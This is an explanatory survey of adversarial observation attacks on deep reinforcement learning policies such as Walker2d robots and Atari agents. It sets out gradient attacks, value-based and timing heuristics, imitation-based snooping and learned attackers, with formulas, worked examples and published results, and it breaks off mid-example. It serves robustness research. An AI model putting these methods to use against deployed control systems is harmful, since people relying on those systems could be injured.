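# Learned versus heuristic observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

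## How an agent is attacked through its observations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network. The trained network takes in a description of the current situation and outputs an action, many hundreds of times in a row. Since 2017, researchers have shown in many tasks that small, deliberate changes to that description can ruin the agent's performance.

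*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) reports an attack on an agent that won every point at the video game Pong. Changing each pixel by at most one part in 255 made the agent lose every point. The attack applied a fixed rule to each frame separately, using the gradients of the agent's network to compute a change that would turn it away from its preferred move. An attacker can also be an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with the victim's losses as its reward. Anyone testing how badly a policy can fail must choose one of these approaches or combine them.

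### A walking robot

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has seven body parts and six hinges. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page documents the current version; the attack experiments used earlier versions, which differ in details such as the friction under one foot.

The robot's *state* is the position and velocity of every part of its body. Its *observation* is the 17 numbers that the network receives. Eight are positions (the height and tilt of the torso and six joint angles) and nine are velocities. The observation omits the robot's distance along the track, so it differs slightly from the state even without an attack. Papers on these attacks mostly ignore this difference and write $s$ for both.

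The robot chooses an *action* $a$ every 0.008 seconds of simulated time. Each action consists of six torques between −1 and 1. After each action the robot receives a *reward* $r$, which is one point for still being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The *episode* ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds), or earlier if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

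The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The *return* is the sum of all rewards in one episode. For example, a robot that walks at 3.5 metres per second for a full eight-second episode earns a return of about 4,500, including 1,000 for staying upright.

Learning algorithms usually work with a *discounted* return, which gives later rewards less weight:

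$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the textbook definitions of two further quantities. The *state value* is the discounted return that a policy can expect from a given state, and the *action value* is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

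$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. It therefore includes expected future rewards, but only those the policy would earn if it acted undisturbed from the next step on. That condition fails when an attacker also interferes at the next step.

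### What the attacker may change

An observation attack changes the victim's observations without changing the world itself. The *victim* is the trained policy under attack, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading does not move the car, but the car may plan a route that would be safe from the reported position and leads into a wall from its actual one.

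The attacker is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$. The victim picks its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, but the simulator computes the reward and the next state from that action and the true state $s$. The walker falls because it applies torques chosen for a slightly different posture, not because the attacker pushes it.

If the attacker could report anything at all, the problem would be trivial, so the literature limits it to a set of observations close to the truth. The usual set is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the distance between two lists of numbers by their largest single difference:

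$$B_\epsilon(s) = \left\{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\right\}.$$

The radius $\epsilon$ is the *budget*. The standard value for Walker2d is 0.05, which applies after the program normalizes the observations, usually by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Even a small budget leaves the attacker many choices, because it can move all 17 numbers in a Walker2d observation at once, each up or down. The ball around a single observation has $2^{17}$, or 131,072, corners. The budget resets at every step and unused budget does not carry over, so any gain from planning comes from choosing better directions.

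The attacker's aim is to make the victim's expected return as low as possible:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{with } a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)) \text{ and } \nu(s) \in B_\epsilon(s) \text{ for every } s.$$

The published tables report something slightly different, the plain total of rewards per episode, averaged over many episodes.

Several related problems resemble observation attacks but need different methods. Some researchers alter the victim's actions after it has chosen them, or change the simulator's physics, such as the mass of a limb or the friction of the floor. Others corrupt the data the victim learns from, or add an opponent whose moves change the true state of the environment.

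### The victims and their scores

Most of the evidence comes from four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and from a set of Atari video games.

The robots' policies come from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that shifts the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected and caps how far any single update can move it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and trained them for two million steps, or ten million for Ant. PPO estimates state values but no action values, so an attack that needs action values has to get them from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues measured these clean returns, meaning returns without any attack, over 50 episodes per robot:

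| Task | Body | Observed numbers | Torques | Budget $\epsilon$ | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, built for running | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 5,687 |

The budgets differ by a factor of three, so a collapse in Ant and a mild drop in Walker2d do not show that Ant's policy is more fragile.

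Arguments about which attacks cope with many dimensions rely on the size of Ant's observation, which has 111 numbers. According to the older Gym documentation, 84 of these are contact forces on the body parts. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page warns that older versions of the task reported all contact forces as zero when used with newer releases of the simulator's Python interface. In that set-up the robot gets information from only 27 numbers, though an attacker can still alter the other 84.

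A high return in any of these tasks means fast forward movement for the whole episode. Low returns are harder to interpret because the reward rules differ. HalfCheetah has no bonus for staying upright, and its episodes never end early, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. A cheetah that stands still scores about zero, and a clearly negative score generally means that it is running backwards. Walker2d gives a point for every upright step and stops at the first fall. To score below zero, the walker would have to move backwards at more than one metre per second without falling, so in practice a walker whose control has been badly disrupted ends with a modest positive score. A Walker2d return of 1,000 could mean eight seconds of standing still, or two seconds of brisk walking and then a fall.

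Ant lies between the two. It receives the upright bonus but loses half the sum of its squared torques at every step, up to four points with all eight motors at full power, so thrashing on the spot could also produce a negative return. However, Zhang and colleagues show image sequences of both Ant and HalfCheetah in which one attack brings the robot to a halt, with less than a tenth of its clean return, and another makes it travel in the wrong direction, with a large negative return. The second failure is worse for a robot meant to go forward, but a count of "failed episodes" would not distinguish them.

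The Atari victims receive the screen as pixels and choose from at most 18 joystick moves. Some are DQN agents (deep Q-networks), which estimate the value of each move and take the one with the highest value. Others are A2C agents (advantage actor-critic), which learn a policy directly, along with an estimate of the state value. Score ranges differ between games. Pong scores run from −21 to +21, while a good RoadRunner agent earns tens of thousands of points.

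The budget for changing pixels can be very small. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and attacked a DQN agent playing Pong with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level in an eight-bit image. An eight-bit file cannot record a change that small, so the attacker has to alter the numbers inside the program after the scaling. Results at these budgets show a good deal about how sensitive the networks are, but little about what someone could do to a camera.

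### What the attacker knows and when it may act

A *white-box* attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients through its network, which show how the output would change if each observed number changed slightly. A *black-box* attacker can only run the victim and watch what it does. Gradient-based attacks ordinarily need white-box access, but a learned attacker can work without it. Zhang and colleagues treat the victim as part of the environment, feed it altered observations and record the reward it earns.

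Gradient attacks and learned black-box attacks require different kinds of access. Some gradient attacks need only the policy network and the current observation, without rewards or practice episodes. The learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe needs no gradients, but it must run the victim through many practice episodes and see the true state and reward at every step. Someone who has stolen a robot's software but has no simulator could therefore mount the first attack but not the second. An intermediate method, which Zhang and colleagues include among their comparisons, records the victim for 100 episodes, trains an imitation of it, and uses the imitation's gradients to compute observations to show the real victim. The learned attacker of Sun and colleagues uses the victim's network and also practises against the victim.

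In most experiments the attacker alters every observation in the episode, but some researchers let it alter only a few. The attacker then needs a *timing rule* to decide which steps to attack. For the walker, a good moment might be just before a foot lands. Zhang and colleagues cite an early example by Lin and colleagues, who let the attacker alter observations at only a subset of steps and used a generative model to plan how to lure the victim into a chosen state. An attacker limited to a few steps therefore has to do some planning, even if it computes each individual change by gradient.

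### One step or the whole episode

A *heuristic attack* picks a proxy for low return, such as a large change in the victim's action, and optimizes it separately at each step. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. In the walker, for example, the observation that distorts the torques most at one step may only slow the robot a little, while a milder distortion might tip it into a lean from which it cannot recover twenty steps later. A *learned attacker*, whose reward is the negative of the victim's, can discover the milder distortion because the eventual fall increases the attacker's return.

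Safety claims depend on testing with strong attacks, since a policy tested only with weak ones can look robust when it is not. The victim's return under any one attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, so a walker that still scores 3,000 under one attack may score 800 under a better one. Learned attackers also fall short of the worst case when their training goes badly, and that training takes practice episodes, computing time and tuning that a gradient attack does not need. The question is whether an attacker that plans over the whole episode does more damage than one that optimizes each step, and how much more data, computation and tuning it requires.

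## What the heuristic attacks compute

A heuristic attack searches the allowed observations for the one that optimizes an objective, which serves as a proxy for low return. Researchers took the search methods almost unchanged from work on image classifiers. Their new ideas were mostly about the objective and which time steps to attack.

### Fast gradient steps and MinBest

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the *fast gradient sign method* to trained policies. The method treats the network as if it were linear near the current observation. A linear function adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight, so the attacker gets the largest change by moving every input by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of its weight. For a neural network, the gradient of a loss $J$ takes the place of the weights:

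$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_s J(s)\right).$$

An image classifier's loss compares its output with the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim plays well and treated its own preferred action $a^*$ as the correct one:

$$J(\hat{s}) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid \hat{s}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

Raising $J$ lowers the probability of the preferred action, which is why the attack was later named *MinBest*. The attacker needs only the policy network and the current observation. Each attacked step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

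The attack needs an adjustment for DQN agents, because a tiny change in the observation usually leaves the highest-valued action the same, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues converted the action values into probabilities with a softmax (which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to one) and computed the gradient from those. The victim still chose the highest-valued action.

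A small invented example shows the step and its main weakness. A victim with two possible moves observes $s = (0.30, 0.50)$, and the budget is 0.1. It makes its preferred move with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

$$z(\hat{s}) = 0.5 + 4d_1 + d_2 + 30\,d_1 d_2, \qquad d_i = \hat{s}_i - s_i.$$

Without an attack, $z = 0.5$ and $p = 0.62$. The gradient of $z$ at $s$ is $(4, 1)$, so the gradient of $J$ is $(-1.51, -0.38)$. Both components are negative, so the fast gradient step lowers both numbers in $s$ by 0.1, to $(0.20, 0.40)$. If the function were linear, $z$ would fall to 0, but the product term adds 0.3. As a result, $p$ only falls to 0.57, and the victim still prefers the same move.

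*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a number leaves the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the edge:

$$\hat{s}^{\,k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{B_\epsilon(s)}\left[\hat{s}^{\,k} + \eta\, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla J(\hat{s}^{\,k})\right)\right].$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, the same example goes as follows:

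| Iteration | Signs of the gradient of $J$ | Before clipping | After clipping | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −, − | (0.25, 0.45) | (0.25, 0.45) | 0.58 |
| 2 | −, + | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.52 |
| 3 | −, + | (0.15, 0.55) | (0.20, 0.55) | 0.50 |
| 4 | −, + | (0.15, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.48 |

The second sign flips once the first number has moved a little. PGD therefore ends in a different corner of the permitted square, where the victim ranks the other move higher, but it needs four gradients instead of one. On a more complicated function, it could still stop at a merely local optimum.

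*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) credits this kind of repeated search inside the ball to Kurakin and colleagues, who proposed it for images in 2016. Later versions add momentum, a running sum of past gradients that keeps the search from changing direction at every iteration:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu\, v_k + \frac{\nabla J(\hat{s}^{\,k})}{\|\nabla J(\hat{s}^{\,k})\|_1}.$$

The attacker then steps along $v_{k+1}$ instead of along the latest gradient. Korkmaz adapted this idea to reinforcement learning in 2020 with Nesterov momentum. According to *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), her version evaluates the gradient at the look-ahead point $\hat{s}^{\,k} + \mu v_k$, where the accumulated momentum would take the search next. This changes only the search, and the attack still needs the same access as PGD and one gradient per iteration.

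Huang and colleagues attacked every step of the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The policies were trained with DQN, A3C (an earlier relative of A2C) and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO), with up to three policies per game and algorithm and ten episodes per measurement. A per-pixel budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, cut the return by half or more in many cases. DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable. The team also tested an attack that limits the total change over the whole image, so it can change a few pixels strongly. This version did the most damage for the same nominal budget. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

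Gradients from a different policy trained on the same game also worked, though less well. In that experiment, the attacker had no access to the victim's parameters but could train a substitute policy on the game.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that an A3C agent playing Pong tolerated random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel and did badly once the noise reached 0.05. Fast gradient changes worked at far lower levels (most of their experiments used 0.001), so the damage came from the direction of the change rather than its mere presence.

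Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a stronger search, running ten PGD iterations on every frame with a budget of 1/255. A DQN agent's score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. That budget is about four times the 0.001 used in the earlier experiments, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much the extra iterations helped.

### MinQ: aiming at the worst action

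MinBest makes the victim's best action less likely, but this does not necessarily make a bad action more likely. Kos and Song point out that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An attacker could push the victim from one "up" action to the other, which would fully meet MinBest's objective without changing the game.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined the attack through action values. With a fixed list of actions, the attacker picks the one with the lowest value at the true state and raises its probability:

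$$\max_{\hat{s}}\ \pi(a_w \mid \hat{s}), \qquad a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s, a).$$

With continuous actions such as torques, the attacker looks for the observation that triggers the lowest-valued action:

$$\min_{\hat{s}}\ Q\left(s, \pi(\hat{s})\right).$$

*MinQ* is also called the critic attack, after the value network, or critic, that many algorithms train alongside the policy. It requires both networks, and for continuous actions each iteration sends a gradient back through both.

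The team's search computed one gradient direction, tried several random distances along it, and kept the observation whose resulting action had the lowest value at the true state. This made it different from both the fast gradient step and PGD. The team compared it with three other attacks on double DQN agents (a DQN variant that corrects inflated value estimates) in Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The team's attack did the most damage, followed by a "naive" attack that sampled random noise and applied the same value check. Both did more damage than the fast gradient method of Huang and colleagues and a descent method that followed the new objective for the same number of iterations without checking the result.

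Random guesses with a value check outperformed gradients without one, so much of the improvement probably came from the check rather than the new objective. Random samples easily cover the observations in those tasks, which contain only four and two numbers, but they would not easily cover a robot's observations of 17 or 111 numbers.

Zhang and colleagues later found an error in the version for continuous actions. Pattanaik and colleagues had computed the gradient of $Q(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$, with the false observation in both places. That quantity also falls when the false observation merely looks like a bad situation. For the walker, an observation resembling a stumble may have a low value even if the torques it triggers are harmless. The corrected search keeps the true state in the first place:

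$$\hat{s}^{\,k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{B_\epsilon(s)}\left[\hat{s}^{\,k} - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat{s}^{\,k}} Q\left(s, \pi(\hat{s}^{\,k})\right)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues found this form more successful. It does not help against PPO victims, which have no action values. An attacker can still search for the observation with the lowest state value $V(\hat{s})$, but this has the same flaw, because an observation with a low value need not lead the victim to take a bad action.

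### Robust Sarsa and MAD

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks that do not use the victim's own value network. *Robust Sarsa* trains a new one. The attacker runs the victim undisturbed and records its transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. (The initials of these five spell Sarsa, the name of a standard learning algorithm.) It then fits a network $Q_\theta$ by minimizing

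$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q_\theta(s'_i, a'_i) - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q_\theta(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i)\right]^2.$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second penalizes estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, for instance by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, the gradient could follow an error in the value network toward an action that is not bad. After training, the attacker runs the corrected MinQ search with $Q_\theta$.

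Robust Sarsa therefore needs recorded episodes with rewards and some training before the attack starts, in addition to the policy network. It is still a heuristic attack because the victim acts undisturbed in those episodes, so the attack estimates values as if nobody will interfere after the current step.

*MAD*, the maximal action difference attack, uses no values at all. Its motivation is a theorem in the same paper. Let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the victim's value under the worst possible attack, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute terms, and $D_{TV}$ the total variation distance, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far two probability distributions differ. Then

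$$\max_s \left[V^\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{TV}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}.$$

If no allowed observation changes the victim's action much, no attack can reduce its value much. The bound is loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while the value can never fall by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The theorem therefore restricts the loss only when the action distributions differ by less than about one percent. MAD searches for a large change in the action, but such a change need not cause a large loss.

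A PPO policy for a robot outputs an average torque $\mu(s)$ for each motor and adds random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. For such a policy MAD solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each shift relative to the motor's usual noise, so a shift of 0.1 in a torque with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 0.3 in one with a standard deviation of 0.3. The objective has its minimum, zero, at $\hat{s} = s$, so its gradient there is zero and a single fast gradient step would leave the observation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each gradient step to move the search away from this starting point. MAD needs only the policy network, but it computes several gradients at each time step.

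They tested the attacks on every step of 50 episodes, with one PPO agent per robot. The attack budget was 0.075 for Humanoid, a two-legged robot with arms whose observations contain 376 numbers. The other two robots had their usual budgets.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
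| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

The Walker2d column is the most informative. MAD reduced the agent's return by about 3 percent, no more than random noise did, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by about 80 percent with the same perturbation budget. The agent apparently tolerated torques quite different from its usual ones, as long as they weren't chosen to do harm. On Humanoid, the two attacks did almost the same damage. The critic attack's poor results are weak evidence about MinQ in general, because a PPO agent supplies only a state value.

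### Snooping: attacking an imitation

The attacks described above all use gradients from the victim or from a substitute trained in the victim's environment. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker with neither. This attacker can alter what the victim sees and eavesdrop on some of the traffic between the victim and its environment, but it cannot run the environment.

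The attacker trains a model on whatever it can observe. If it can see the victim's actions, it trains an *imitator* that predicts the action from the observation. If it can see only the rewards, it trains a model to predict the discounted return that follows each observation. If it can see neither, it trains a model to predict the next frame, which indirectly reflects the victim's moves. It then computes changes to the observations that attack its own model, and shows the changed observations to the victim.

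The experiments covered DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, with an attack on every step and ten episodes per measurement. Small random noise alone had hurt ordinary agents, so the team first trained the victim agents to tolerate it. The team trained each attack model for 2.5 million iterations on a rolling buffer of 100,000 recorded examples. Attacks computed on the imitator lowered scores about as much as attacks computed on a substitute agent trained in the real game. Attacks computed on the return predictor generally needed larger budgets. Those computed on the frame predictor were weaker still, except on Breakout, where the current frame and action fully determine the next frame.

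Momentum did not improve these attacks over a single fast gradient step. Inkawhich and colleagues suspected that a more finely optimized change fits the model imitating the victim too closely and transfers less well to the victim itself. An attacker without the victim's gradients may therefore gain nothing from better optimization.

The original paper used fast gradient and momentum steps, but an attacker can use the imitation policy with any objective that needs only a policy. For robots, the imitation predicts torques instead of choosing an action from a list. The version called Snooping in the 2021 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues computes MAD on such an imitation. Once the imitation is trained, each step takes about as much computation as white-box MAD.

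### Choosing the steps to attack

An attacker who may alter only a few observations must choose among $2^L$ schedules in an episode of $L$ steps. Trying them all is infeasible, so early attacks used fixed rules to choose one.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

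$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

The *strategically timed attack* alters the observation whenever the gap $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For DQN victims, a softmax converts the network's values into probabilities. The rule adds almost no computation, because the victim's network already produces the outputs it needs. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far away, since almost any paddle movement will do, and large when the ball is about to arrive.

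At the chosen steps, Lin and colleagues altered the observation to make the victim take its least preferred action. They used a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest input change that produces a given output, and stopped once the change was below 0.007 per pixel. The victims were A3C and DQN agents on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. Attacking an average of 25 percent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

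The same paper describes an "enchanting attack", which lures the victim to a target state instead of minimizing its return. It predicts future frames, samples 2,000 action sequences at a time to find one that leads to the target, and then alters each observation so that the victim takes those actions. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, whose random enemies made the frames harder to predict.

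Kos and Song used the victim's value estimate to time their attack. They altered their Pong agent's observations only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that a mistake does the most harm just before the agent scores. This rule altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which affected about 125. In another test, they computed a new change only every tenth frame and reused it in between. This worked as well as computing one for every frame and needed only a tenth as many gradients, though the attacker still altered every observation.

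Both rules measure something about the present step and infer that it matters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to calculate the consequences instead. (This is a different group from the one that attacked Pong with a budget of 0.0002.) Their *critical point attack* trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker predicts where the victim will be $M$ steps later if left alone, and where it will be after each possible sequence of $N$ forced actions. It attacks if some sequence changes a measure of danger $T$ by more than a threshold:

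$$\left|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\right| > \Delta.$$

Here $s'$ is the predicted state with the forced actions, and $s$ is the predicted state without them. The attacker designs $T$ separately for each task. In the driving simulator TORCS, $T$ was the car's distance from the centre of the track. In Pong and Breakout, $T$ combined the distance between paddle and ball with the chance that the ball would get past.

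For TORCS, the attack forced one action and looked three steps ahead. It tried 200 steering angles at every step, so it made about 600 predictions per step before computing any change to the observation. The model had trained on about 20 million frames and identified critical moments with 81.5 percent accuracy. Altering one observation was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The strategically timed attack needed 80 steps, or 20 percent of the episode, for the same effect.

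The team's plots suggest why. The driver strongly preferred one action on the straights because driving fast earned high rewards there. The preference gap therefore triggered attacks on the straights, where the car could recover. The critical point attack came just before a corner.

The critical point attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the preference rule needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. These counts seem to refer to a single point or life rather than a whole game, since six steps at the reported attack rate of 9 percent imply a stretch of only about 67 steps. The comparison also favours the critical point attack because it uses a model of the game and a hand-made measure of danger, and the preference rule uses neither. The same paper includes an attacker that learns when to attack through reinforcement learning and needs no such measure.

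Inkawhich and colleagues built a similar one-step forecast from overheard data. Their attacker predicts the next frame for each action, estimates the return from each frame, and attacks when the estimates differ widely. This did better than attacking at random moments, but worse than Lin and colleagues' rule applied to a substitute agent trained in the real game.

### From the stand-in to the return

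Each of these attacks replaces the return with an objective that is easier to compute, and needs an assumption to connect that objective with a low return. For example, *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) states that if the victim's policy is optimal, maximizing the cross-entropy between the attacked and unattacked policies gives the same observations as minimizing the expected action value.

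One simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the victim's log-probabilities equal its action values minus a constant $c(s)$ for each state. Then

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \log \pi(a \mid s) = c(s) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, Q(s, a),$$

and since $c(s)$ does not depend on $\hat{s}$, raising the left side lowers the expected value of the victim's action. The attacker can then do without a value network, because the policy already ranks the actions by value. A policy that has learned its task only partly may rank them differently.

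Even perfect action values leave out any interference after the current step. Small solvable examples show that this can make a MinQ attacker who alters every observation choose the wrong action. The other methods rely on looser assumptions:

| Method | Stand-in for low return | Assumption that connects it with the return |
|---|---|---|
| MinBest | Low probability of the preferred action | The victim's preferred action is good and the likely replacements are clearly worse |
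| MinQ | Low estimated value of the action taken | The estimates are accurate, even for actions the victim rarely takes, and the attack stops after this step |
| Robust Sarsa | The same, from a smoother value network | As for MinQ, and the smoothing does not hide actions that are truly bad |
| MAD | Large change in the action | Actions far from the victim's usual one earn less |
| Snooping | MinBest or MAD, computed on an imitation | Changes that mislead the imitation also mislead the victim |
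| Preference gap (timing) | Strong preference for one action | The victim has strong preferences where mistakes are costly |
| Value threshold (timing) | High estimated value | Mistakes cost most shortly before a reward |
| Critical point (timing) | Large predicted change in a measure of danger | The measure reflects lost reward, and the harm appears within the few steps predicted |

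## How an attacker is trained by reinforcement learning

A learned attacker trains on the victim's rewards with the sign reversed, so it does not need a proxy objective for lowering the victim's return. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker as long as the victim's policy stays fixed.

### Victim and environment as one decision problem

Reinforcement learning algorithms are built for *Markov decision processes*, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that attacking a fixed victim is a problem of this kind. The attacker's state is the true state $s$, and its action is the false observation $\hat{s}$. The victim becomes part of the attacker's environment. If $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$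 to $s'$, the attacker faces the probabilities

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a),$$

and whenever the victim receives a reward $r$, the attacker receives $-r$. A false observation outside the permitted set earns a large penalty, so the best attacker never uses one.

The result holds because a fixed victim always turns observations into actions by the same rule, much as the simulator turns torques into motion. It would fail if the victim kept learning during the attack, since the same false observation would have different effects at different times. A victim with memory also complicates the result, because its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. Zhang and colleagues included such victims in their 2021 paper and gave the attackers networks with memory too.

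Under mild conditions a Markov decision process has a best policy, so a worst possible attacker exists. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the problem more generally and lets the attacker draw the false observation at random. Randomness gives the attacker no advantage, however, because some deterministic attacker always does at least as much damage. The victim's value under the worst attack, $\tilde{V}$, satisfies

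$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right],$$

where $R(s,a,s')$ is the victim's reward for the transition. MinQ minimizes the same expression with the ordinary value $V^\pi(s')$ in place of $\tilde{V}(s')$.

In a small problem, a program can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The 2021 paper gives a grid example in which the victim earns +1 for reaching a target and −1 for hitting a trap. The victim's policy is a table, not a neural network, and the attacker may report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one. Without an attack, the victim walks straight to the target. Under the worst attack, it hits a trap repeatedly and its total reward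 falls without limit.

This method can't be used on Walker2d. Each state is a list of real numbers, so there are too many states to tabulate, and the attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities. It has to learn from practice episodes.

### SA-RL, one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, which later papers call SA-RL, is a neural network $\nu_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$. For the robots it has two hidden layers of 64 units, like the victim. Training repeats the following loop:

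1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$, and the program samples a proposed change $\Delta$ from the network's output distribution, with one number for each number in the observation.
2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips the result to the budget, which gives $\hat{s}$.
3. The victim receives $\hat{s}$ and picks an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$.
4. The simulator computes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ from $a$ and the true state.
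5. The program stores $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$.

After a batch of such steps, PPO updates $\phi$ and the loop repeats with the updated attacker. Clipping replaces the penalty in the theorem because it keeps the attacker's output within the budget.

With a budget of 0.05, clipping reduces proposed changes of 0.08 and 0.30 to 0.05, so both produce the same observation. If the network's typical proposals move far beyond the budget, its random variations no longer affect the observation, and it may stop learning about smaller changes or changes in the opposite direction.

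An invented transition in Walker2d shows what the attacker learns from. For brevity, it includes only three of the 17 observed numbers and one of the six torques.

| Quantity | Torso tilt | Hip angle | Knee speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True observation (normalized) | 0.40 | −1.10 | 0.75 |
| Proposed change | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Change after clipping | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| What the victim receives | 0.35 | −1.08 | 0.80 |

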